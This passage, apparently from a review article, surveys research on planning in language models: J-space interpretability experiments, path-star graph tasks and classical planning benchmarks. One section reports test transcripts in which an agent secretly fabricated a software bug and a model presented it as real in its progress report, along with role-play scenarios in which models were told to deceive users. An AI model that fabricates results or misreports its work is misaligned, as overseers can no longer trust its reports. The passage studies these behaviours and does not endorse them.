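Gurnee and colleagues tried such swaps on 50 two-step prompts, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The new answer became the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model tested, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A failed swap could mean that the model relied on a shortcut, like the direct path from Dallas to Austin, or that the lens direction didn't match the model's representation of the concept. The researchers think this mismatch explains some of the failures. A successful swap is stronger evidence, because the new middle step determined the answer despite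 any shortcut from the original wording.

#### The small part that affects the answer

Most of a hidden state lies outside the J-space, and that part might represent the middle step just as usefully. To test this, the team needed a representation of each middle step that didn't come from the lens. For each entity, such as China, they averaged hidden states over prompts that implied it but gave different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average across all the entities.

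They split the result into a part built from 25 lens directions, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the result's variance, and the remainder. For each part, the table gives the share of 90 two-step prompts on which swapping that part produced the matching new answer.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The part of the averaged representation inside the J-space | 61% |
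| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the entity's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The small J-space part therefore worked as well as the lens directions. The remainder had some effect, but this effect nearly disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers. Holding the J-space fixed in those layers also keeps the original entity there, which favours the original answer. So the last row shows that the J-space usually prevails when the two parts disagree, but the remainder might still be able to produce an answer alone.

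#### Changing a planned rhyme

After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

Editing the planned rhyme changed an earlier word, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku's poem about the rabbit. This is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, but the evidence is weaker than the rabbit result because it comes from one couplet and the changed word is immediately before the rhyme. The researchers also applied the swap at every token position, so the result doesn't show that an edit at the line break alone would have been enough.

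### Sums that never appear in the text

Arithmetic lets researchers follow several steps that depend on one another. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. The number 21 reaches the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced each value at one layer at a time. The answer changed only when they replaced a value around the depth where the lens had shown it.

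They also swapped 63 into Sonnet 4.5's internal calculation of the same sum. When 63 replaced 21, the model's most likely answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When 63 replaced 42, it became 70, which is 63 + 7. In each case the model carried out only the operations that remained, which is good evidence that it was using these intermediate results to calculate.

Swapping the original 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space, with only the result entering it. The lens also showed "doubled", which combines the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. Replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, or 21 × 3 + 7.

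The depths are consistent with the limits on longer chains of facts. If the first result appears 71% of the way through the network, few layers remain for further steps. The model might still manage a sum with more steps if it reached the first result earlier or combined some operations.

#### Calculating while copying a sentence

In these examples, the hidden calculation leads to the next word. Gurnee and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4.5 could work out an answer it didn't need for the sentence it was writing. They asked it to calculate 3² − 2 while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers, then "seven", and in the last layers "edly", the rest of the word.

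Instructions like this give only limited control over the J-space. A concept or sum almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt didn't mention it, but naming it in the prompt was nearly as effective as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept or sum did little to keep it out of the lens. Calling it irrelevant to the task worked better.

Holding something else in mind also interfered with the arithmetic. The answer appeared among the lens's top five words in 95% of trials when the sum was the only extra task, and in 72% when the model also had to concentrate on a concept such as citrus fruits. The answer and the concept rarely appeared at the same token. When the model had two concepts and no calculation, both appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict.

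### Using the same representation for different questions

These swaps show that later computations can use a result in the J-space, but if the J-space is a common format, several different computations should be able to use the same result. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test with four questions about France. When the same swap replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. If each question had used a separate representation of the country, one swap should not have changed all four answers.

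The full test covered four kinds of concept, with four questions about each. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, some of the time with months, rarely with animals, and in none of the 48 trials with number words. Across all 192 trials, 76 swaps succeeded, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

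Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the results with numbers. The model may work with small numbers outside the J-space, which would be a limit on what the J-space does. Or it may represent them in directions that the lens doesn't match, which would be a fault of the method. In the longer sum, swapping 21 or 42 worked but swapping the 4 or 17 from the prompt did not, which suggests that the first explanation could be part of the answer.

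The network's weights are also evidence for a common format. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplify lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small group of attention heads mainly copies lens directions between positions. When the researchers switched off these heads, about 1% of those in the middle layers, the model's success rate at identifying a concept they had inserted into its hidden states fell from 54% to 9%. In ordinary text, switching them off changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions.

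### What a model can do without the J-space

For some tasks, a model uses information without relying on its representation in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that didn't name its language, then replaced the J-space representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that interrupted the passage.

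The results were similar across eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, including those that the swap didn't affect. Like any probe, the lens can therefore detect information without showing that the model uses it for the task.

The contrast is even clearer when the model counts characters, which it has to do to break lines at a consistent width. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and the swap changed this to "S". The model seems to bring the count into the J-space only when it has to report the number or do something unusual with it.

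Deliberately avoiding a word can also require the J-space. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as France, and asked it to name either that concept or something else of the same kind. When they removed the concept's direction from the earlier middle layers, the model could still name France, but it became about five times as likely to say France when asked for a different country. The model apparently needs that early representation to avoid the word.

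#### Suppressing the whole J-space

The team then suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each token position, they removed the ten most active lens directions, except any that matched the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the immediate answer. Light, medium and heavy suppression covered different ranges of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero under heavy suppression. Predictions changed much less at most positions in ordinary text.

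They also tested a wider set of tasks, using the smaller Haiku 4.5 without suppression as a reference.

| Essentially unaffected, even by heavy suppression | Fell well below Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Two-step questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Answering trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Extracting answers from a passage (SQuAD) | Completing analogies |
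| Judging sentiment | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| Judging whether sentences are acceptable English (CoLA) | Translation, summarising and writing sonnets |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can still classify and extract information but struggles to generate content that depends on what it has inferred. Anthropic's summary also lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. That claim is too broad, given the poor TriviaQA results.

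The results in the table may also have a simpler explanation. Most tasks on the left give the model the answer or a few options, while those on the right require it to produce words that aren't in the prompt. The researchers protected only the likely next tokens, so they may sometimes have removed a word the model needed a little later. That could harm a translation or summary even if the model's reasoning were intact. The targeted swaps are better evidence about reasoning because they change an answer in a specific, predictable way.

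On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, suppression did much less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. A model has less need to keep a result in the J-space once it has written that result down.

### Training the model to reflect when asked

If a model's unwritten reasoning uses representations of things it could say, training it to answer a question differently should also affect what it does when the question isn't asked. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with Haiku 4.5 by interrupting tasks partway through, asking the model to reflect, and training it on answers that applied ethical principles to the situation. They didn't train it on how to continue the tasks.

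They then tested the model without interruptions or questions. In 27 long transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. The model had to write a progress report, which a language model graded from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. When the researchers removed the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25.

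A second test used role-play scenarios with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing a similar set of directions raised it only to 0.23. The same removal raised the original model's score to 0.48, so some of the increase was unrelated to the training. Both tests support the prediction, but much of the improvement in the second must depend on something other than the removed directions.

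### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels between the J-space and the workspace in people. The J-space contains reportable information, makes it available to many computations, and plays little part in routine ones. They also identify several differences, and those in capacity and recurrence matter most for reasoning.

Several directions can describe one idea, so the estimated 25 active directions may represent fewer than 25 ideas. After a list of eight animals, the lens showed many animal words, including some that hadn't appeared yet, which suggests that the model was representing the category. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. By this measure, its capacity is much closer to the three or four items that people can usually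 hold in working memory. The model has less need to hold everything at once, though, because attention can retrieve earlier hidden states without the decay that affects human memory.

Another difference is how information enters the workspace. In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either sets off a sudden, widespread response or fades away, an effect called ignition. Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that the Anthropic team had not shown anything like this. The team was still working on its study and added analyses, partly in response to Dehaene and Naccache's questions.

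One experiment used sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", completed with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. The early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the hidden states settled close to one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but the part of the hidden states outside the J-space made a similar switch, less sharply and somewhat later. The commentary discusses this point under the heading "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated."

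The brain's workspace also depends on recurrent loops, which can keep a thought active and process it further. A standard transformer has no such loops within a forward pass. Dehaene and Naccache point out that successive layers could do some of the same work, and that writing tokens and reading them back also creates a loop. A model that answers immediately can't use that loop, so it has to rely on its layers.

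Global workspace theory is a theory of conscious access, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache urge caution about parallels with the human mind, noting that the model differs in anatomy and sense of self and has no body or lasting memories of events.

### Limits of the lens and evidence from other models

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it handles concepts with names longer than one token poorly, showing photosynthesis, for example, only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a direction for each of about 12,700 common words from hidden states recorded just before the model would write that word. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model answered "Russian". Using these directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the answer to "German",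 but swapping only the first fragments of the two names did not. This version of the lens sometimes shows the answer too early and misses the steps before it.

A list of words also leaves out how concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could represent a fact about spiders or three separate ideas. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts or predict whether a given task will use the J-space. An empty or confusing readout is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't reasoning.

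The main experiments all use Anthropic's models, and Anthropic also invited and published the commentaries, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One commentary, by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. This makes it less likely that the J-space is peculiar to Claude, though it doesn't extend every result to other models. Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and prompts, so other researchers can repeat the swaps and suppression tests on open models. Gurnee and colleagues don't yet know whether small models have a J-space, or how early in pretraining it appears.

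## Finding a path through a graph: when next-token training fails to teach looking ahead

Critics of language models often argue that a system producing one token at a time can't plan, because its errors accumulate. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made this case in a 2024 lecture. Suppose a model picks each token correctly 99% of the time. The chance that 100 tokens in a row are all correct is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and for 200 tokens it is about 13%. If $\epsilon$ is the chance of an error at each token and $L$ is the length of the answer, then

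$$P(\text{all correct}) = (1-\epsilon)^L$$

However small $\epsilon$ is, this falls towards zero as the answer gets longer.

The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of error regardless of the tokens before it, that only one answer is correct, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. These assumptions often fail. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", nearly all the risk of error is in the last word. Most requests have many acceptable answers, so an unexpected word isn't necessarily an error. A model that writes out its reasoning can also correct an earlier mistake.

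Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, add that the argument is about whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it has one. A model that picks the right next token 99% of the time has already learned which step to take, and a program that checks its output and makes it backtrack might fix the remaining errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan are more concerned that next-token training might fail to teach the model the right step at all.

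### A task with one hard choice

To test this, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task. It uses a graph, which is a set of numbered points and the connections between them. Several arms of equal length lead out from one start point, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three arms:

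- 4, 9, 1, 3
- 4, 8, 2, 7
- 4, 5, 10, 6

The model receives the nine connections one at a time in random order (perhaps 2–7, then 4–5, then 9–1 and so on), not grouped into arms as above. The start, 4, and the goal, 7, come next. The correct answer is "4 8 2 7".

Only the choice of 8 requires looking ahead. The start connects to 9, 8 and 5, which differ only in where their arms end. The simplest method is to work backwards from the goal, from 7 to 2, then to 8, then to the start. Once the model has written 8, it has only one connection to follow at each step, first to 2 and then to 7.

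### How the correct answer gets in the way

In standard training, known as teacher-forcing, the model predicts each token of an answer after seeing the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. When the model has to predict 2, it has already seen "4 8", so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

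The shortcut works for every point after the first choice. Once the model has learned it, it makes almost no error on the later points and has nothing more to learn from them. Only the error on the first choice is left to train the model to search backwards. This search is hard to learn because it takes several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup spoils the result. If the model could perform any of $C$ operations at each of $l$ steps, it might have to try $C^l$ combinations before any of them improved its answers. A model that doesn't find the right combination can only pick an arm at random, so with $d$ arms it will be right $1/d$ of the time.

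In Wu and colleagues' sine task, by contrast, ordinary training taught early positions to prepare for later tokens. The later answers in that task stayed hard unless earlier positions had done some of the computation, so errors kept propagating back, whereas the later answers in the path-star task are easy without any preparation.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and a model based on Mamba, an architecture that doesn't use attention, from scratch. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. Each model learned from 200,000 graphs of one shape and then had to solve new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large. The number of points in each arm includes the start.

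| Graph | Picking an arm at random | Standard training | Trained on the first choice only | Trained without the correct prefix | Trained on reversed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 points | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 20 points | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 points | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 5 points | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
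| 20 arms of 5 points | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

With standard training, all three models did no better than picking an arm at random. To check that the models had learned the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan started the answer with a randomly chosen arm. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When the small transformer received the correct first choice, it remained accurate even on arms of 40 points, so the failure happened entirely at the first step and the error-accumulation argument doesn't explain it.

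Removing the later points from training didn't help, as the column for the first choice shows. The shortcut therefore hinders learning the first choice indirectly, by leaving the model with a problem that is too hard to learn from that choice alone.

#### Reversing or hiding the answer

When GPT-2 Large had to write the answer backwards, as "7 2 8 4", every step became a single lookup and it solved nearly every graph. The model can therefore learn the backward search if it writes the steps in that order. The reversed answer is in effect a chain of thought that ends with the path's first step.

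The other successful method, teacherless training, replaces the correct answer in the model's input with dummy tokens. The model has to predict every point from the graph alone, so it can't use the shortcut. To succeed, it must work out the whole path before it writes the first point. GPT-2 Large succeeded on graphs with up to ten arms of five points, and on graphs with two arms of ten points (98.8% accuracy). During training it became accurate on the later points first, which suggests it learned to work backwards from the goal.

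These successes show that a transformer can plan a path in its hidden states, and that standard training stopped GPT-2 Large from learning to. But teacherless training is difficult. GPT-2 Large couldn't even learn its training examples for the graphs with the longest arms or with twenty arms. The small transformer succeeded only on the simplest graph, and the Mamba model failed on all of them.

### Small changes that make the task learnable

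Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the same failure could affect story writing. An author may have to decide how to resolve a conflict before describing how it starts. A model in training is given the conflict before it has to predict the resolution, so it might learn to produce a resolution that fits without learning to set one up. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

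Frydenlund reproduced the original failure but found that it depended partly on how the prompt presented the graph. When he kept each arm's connections together and put the start and goal before the graph, all 11 training runs succeeded for each number of arms from two to five. He later pointed out in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) that this result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the layout lets a model find the first choice by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal. He therefore tried a layout that interleaved the arms but kept each arm's connections in order. Small transformers could still learn the task, so part of the original difficulty comes from connections that appear in the wrong order for a model that can attend only to earlier positions.

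His other changes left the connections in random order. One hid part of the correct answer during training or replaced it with random points. If the model has to predict 2 in the example without seeing the 8 before it, it has to find the point that comes before 7, which is the first step of the backward search it needs to choose 8. Hiding different points gives the model practice at searches of different lengths. With this change, small transformers learned the task through next-token prediction, although they succeeded less often as the arms became longer or more numerous.

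Frydenlund concludes that the original claim against next-token prediction is unfounded, or at least extremely limited. His experiments show that next-token prediction can teach this kind of search, but the hidden points work because they provide practice that the original task lacks. A model could still fail to learn to look ahead where its training data lack such practice, and nobody has measured how often that happens in ordinary text.

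### Training on several tokens at once

Another remedy is multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several later tokens at each position instead of only the next one. Teacherless training is one version. In Frydenlund's version, the model ranks upcoming points by how soon they appear in the answer, which also made the task learnable. He reports that Yin and colleagues tested a much simpler version in 2024, in which the model predicted which points were in the correct arm but not their order. This version solved the task in most cases and did nearly as well as the more elaborate architecture they had proposed.

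Multi-token prediction may also help with tasks with more than one right answer. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, use the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first to choose "shoes" and "spies". They turned this into an abstract task in which the model writes two "siblings" followed by their shared "parent". The model has to learn from examples which siblings belong to which parent, then produce new combinations.

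Choosing the parent first would be the efficient way to do this, because with $m$ parents and $n$ children each, the model would need to learn only $m \cdot n$ parent-child links. In standard training, however, the model is given both siblings before it predicts the parent, so it can identify the parent without having planned it. It then has to learn the sibling pairs individually, and there are on the order of $m \cdot n^2$ of them.

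Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on the sibling task and three others, then measured the share of its outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Mixing teacherless training with ordinary next-token training raised this share on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on two of them. The comparison was conservative because they used a learning rate that favoured next-token training.

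Results were less consistent for smaller models. Teacherless training did little or nothing for a transformer with 86 million parameters. But diffusion models of about that size, which fill in masked text over several rounds instead of generating it from left to right, scored up to five times higher than the transformer trained on next tokens. Nagarajan and colleagues also cite Gloeckle and colleagues (2024), who found that another form of multi-token prediction made models of around 300 million parameters worse.

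The benefits look much smaller outside tasks designed to need planning. When Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles, teacherless training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied on one dataset, but not consistently on another. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that multi-token prediction only modestly reduced their models' tendency to focus on the next token. Nagarajan and colleagues also expect the advantage to shrink with more training data, because a model with enough examples can learn the sibling pairs one by one.

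### How many steps a model can discover

The path-star task has only one decision. Saparov and colleagues tested transformers on more varied graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025). According to Frydenlund's summary, the models could learn to search, but learning became harder as graphs grew, and letting the models write out a systematic search did not solve this. But when the training data mixed short and long searches, small transformers could search at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in a single forward pass.

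Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested how far models get without this mixture. They trained each model on path-star graphs of a single depth (the number of points after the start in each arm). The model had to name only the first point after the start on the correct path, and training gave it no other information about that path. To solve a graph, it had to discover the whole search at once.

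| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth with above-chance results |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

These figures are based on a lenient criterion. A model passed at a given depth if it was detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms, even if it made many mistakes. GPT-5.4's seven steps therefore don't mean it can reliably plan seven steps ahead. Its result is also harder to compare with the others because Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune it. In the models they could fine-tune, putting examples in the prompt led to similar depths to fine-tuning, though less reliably.

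Xu and colleagues' small transformer succeeded at depth 3 but failed at depth 4. This is compatible with the complete failure Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, since their shortest arms had a depth of 4, although Xu and colleagues present the depth 3 success as contradicting it. The larger models' results are a clearer advance. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o solved depths 4 and 5, while GPT-2 Large couldn't solve depth 4 with standard training.

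#### Discovering a search and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues found that models first learned to name any point next to the start, which gives chance accuracy. The models then either learned the search and became almost perfect, or memorised the training graphs. On graphs with ten arms, the small transformer didn't get past the first stage. The larger models solved these easily but failed on deeper graphs, even one with two arms of depth 6, which has only 13 points. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help, so serial depth apparently wasn't what limited it.

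No model fine-tuned directly on graphs of depth 6, 7 or 8 beat chance, but models fine-tuned on shallower graphs could handle depths up to 8 without further training. When these models failed on deeper graphs, they often named a point partway along the correct arm. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. The model had apparently followed the correct arm back from the goal but stopped before reaching the start.

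The difficulty also disappeared when training included the intermediate steps. Models trained to write out the backward search solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. GPT-2 Large's success on the graph with two arms of ten points, which has a depth of 9, is further evidence. Teacherless training taught this much older model to predict every point on the path, and it planned further ahead in its hidden states than GPT-4o did when trained on the first choice alone.

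Xu and colleagues argue that if such limits apply more widely, models will have to write out complicated plans, which people can then read and check. Their results support this only for strategies that a model has to discover from the final answers to problems of a single depth. Ordinary training data contain easy and hard versions of many problems, much like the mixture of problems that let Saparov and colleagues' small models search 15 steps ahead. The limit for a familiar kind of problem could therefore be well above seven steps.

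### Searching a memorised graph

In all of these path-star experiments, each prompt contained a new graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) instead had a transformer memorise one very large path-star graph. The training data included every connection, in both directions, and the complete paths for some of the arms. They then gave the model the end point of another arm and asked for the path to it from the start. The model had seen each connection in that arm but never the whole path.

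The model succeeded even on massive graphs. This is surprising if it stores each connection as a separate association. On that view, the score for going from point $u$ to point $v$ is

$$f(u,v)=\Phi(u)^{\top} W\,\Phi(v)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ and $\Phi(v)$ are the vectors that represent the two points and $W$ is a table of connections. The vectors themselves are arbitrary, so finding the first point would take one lookup for every step of the arm, which is the search that models had failed to discover.

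Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the vectors were not arbitrary. Points that were close together in the graph had similar vectors, even if they had never appeared together in training. In the simplest form of this arrangement, the model needs no separate table:

$$f(u,v)=\Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v)$$

A model with such vectors can compare the goal with each point next to the start and pick the most similar one, which reduces the search to a single step of comparison, however long the arm is. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain why training produces this arrangement, since separate associations would fit the data equally well.

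The pattern was reversed for chains of facts, which models combined more easily when the prompt supplied them. The kind of connection may explain this difference. Every connection in a path-star graph means the same thing, so closeness is enough to identify the right arm. But Texas is closely linked to both its capital and its largest city, so closeness can't distinguish between them. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their account so far comes only from symbolic tasks.

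### Look-ahead in a chess network

Ma and Rui cite a 2024 study in which Jenner and colleagues found evidence of learned look-ahead inside a chess-playing neural network that isn't a language model. Choosing a chess move resembles the first choice in a path-star graph, because a good move depends on what can happen several moves later. But chess positions vary in how much look-ahead they need, from an immediate capture to a long sequence of moves. A network trained on this range can learn to look one move ahead before it has to look further, which may be why it can learn to look ahead when models trained on path-star graphs of a single depth often can't.

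## Solving planning puzzles by reasoning in writing

Most path-star experiments test what a model can work out before it writes anything. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can solve much longer problems. The best evidence for this comes from classical planning, a field of AI that is older than language models and has its own standard problems, competitions and software.

### A planning problem with three blocks

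A classical planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment, such as "c is on a". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds and removes. An action $x$ is possible in state $s$ if $\text{pre}(x) \subseteq s$, and it leads to the new state

$$s' = \big(s \setminus \text{del}(x)\big) \cup \text{add}(x)$$

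A plan is a sequence of possible actions that ends in a state where the goal is true.

In Blocksworld, the most common test problem, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block, or stack it on another block. The hand can take a block only if nothing is on top of it.

Suppose that c is on a, and that a and b are on the table. The goal is to have a on b and b on c. Six actions solve the problem:

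| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack c from a | c is on a, nothing is on c, the hand is empty | The hand holds c; a and b are on the table |
| Put down c | The hand holds c | All three blocks are on the table |
| Pick up b | b is on the table, nothing is on b, the hand is empty | The hand holds b; a and c are on the table |
| Stack b on c | The hand holds b, nothing is on c | b is on c; a and c are on the table |
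| Pick up a | a is on the table, nothing is on a, the hand is empty | The hand holds a; b is on c |
| Stack a on b | The hand holds a, nothing is on b | a is on b, and b is on c |

The order matters, so a solver has to consider the whole goal before choosing its first moves. Putting b on c first would achieve half of the goal but leave a at the bottom of the pile. Moving c aside and putting a on b would achieve the other half, but a would have to come off before b could move.

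Researchers usually write such problems in a formal language called PDDL so software can check the answers. A program called VAL starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects and finally checks whether the goal has been met. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) gives an example that starts from the same arrangement of blocks. The shortest solution was to pick up b and stack it on c. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, generated a plan to pick up c, stack c on a, stack b on c and stack a on b. VAL rejected this plan at the first action because "pick up" applies only to blocks on the table, and c was on a. The third action was also impossible because the plan never picked up b.

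Checking a plan takes one pass through its actions, but finding one can require searching through a huge number of states. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and ten blocks in almost 59 million.

### New names for the same actions

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues created *PlanBench* (2022) to test language models on such problems. Its standard Blocksworld set contains 600 problems, each with three to five blocks and a solution of 2 to 16 steps. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the same group reported that GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600.

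They then changed only the names. In one version, called Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and "the hand is empty" became "harmony". In another, they replaced the names with random strings of letters and digits. The rules still define the same problem, and planning software solves it just as easily. GPT-4 solved one problem with the misleading names and none with the random ones.

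Most of GPT-4's success must have depended on familiar words, which probably helped it recall similar plans from its training text. If it had worked from the stated preconditions and effects, the names should have mattered little. Words like "attack" could have confused it, but it did no better with random strings, which can't mislead.

According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), Kambhampati's group concluded from such results that language models retrieve approximate answers and can't produce correct plans on their own, because they have no internal model of how actions change the world. The group thought models could still support planning, for example by drafting a plan that conventional software then repairs.

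OpenAI's o1 cast doubt on this conclusion in September 2024. It was one of the first reasoning models, which are models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Kambhampati's group quickly tested it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
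| Llama 3.1 405B, the best model without such training | 62.6% | A few percent at most | 0% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

Disguising the problems still lowered o1-preview's score by about half or more. But it solved 37.3% of the problems with random names, and recalling plans by their wording can't explain that.

### Language models against planning software

PlanBench problems are small enough for a person to solve by hand. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on much larger ones in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Their largest Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 steps to solve. They used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, moving lift passengers to their floors, delivering packages by truck, making sandwiches for children with allergies, and pushing boxes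 around a grid. They generated 45 new problems for each domain so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training. They have since extended the study to models released in 2026.

Each model received the problem in PDDL, along with solved examples from two other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and could not use tools. The plan validator VAL checked its answer, and a valid plan of any length counted as correct.

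For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran three conventional planners: LAMA, which earlier studies often used as a reference, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two winners from the 2023 competition. Each had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The disguised versions replaced every name with a random string, which does not affect conventional planners.

| Planner or model | All domains, standard (of 360) | All domains, disguised (of 360) | Blocksworld, standard (of 45) | Blocksworld, disguised (of 45) |
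|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 26 | 26 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more standard problems than any of the planners, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. Models have improved a lot within a few years. GPT-3.5 solved none of these problems, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 standard ones and no disguised ones.

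With a different mix of domains, though, Scorpion Maidu could easily have beaten Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each did better in four of the eight. Gemini solved 36 more problems than Scorpion Maidu across two domains, making sandwiches and collecting spanners to tighten nuts. Solutions in both repeat the same pattern of actions many times. Gemini solved far fewer problems than Scorpion Maidu in moving lift passengers (36 against 45) and coordinating planetary rovers (16 against 31).

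The models also used far more computing power. A planner runs on a single processor core and often finishes in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Language models also often return invalid plans, which a planner never does. These are good reasons to keep using planning software, but they don't change the finding that some language models can now solve hard planning problems.

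#### How much the meaning of words still matters

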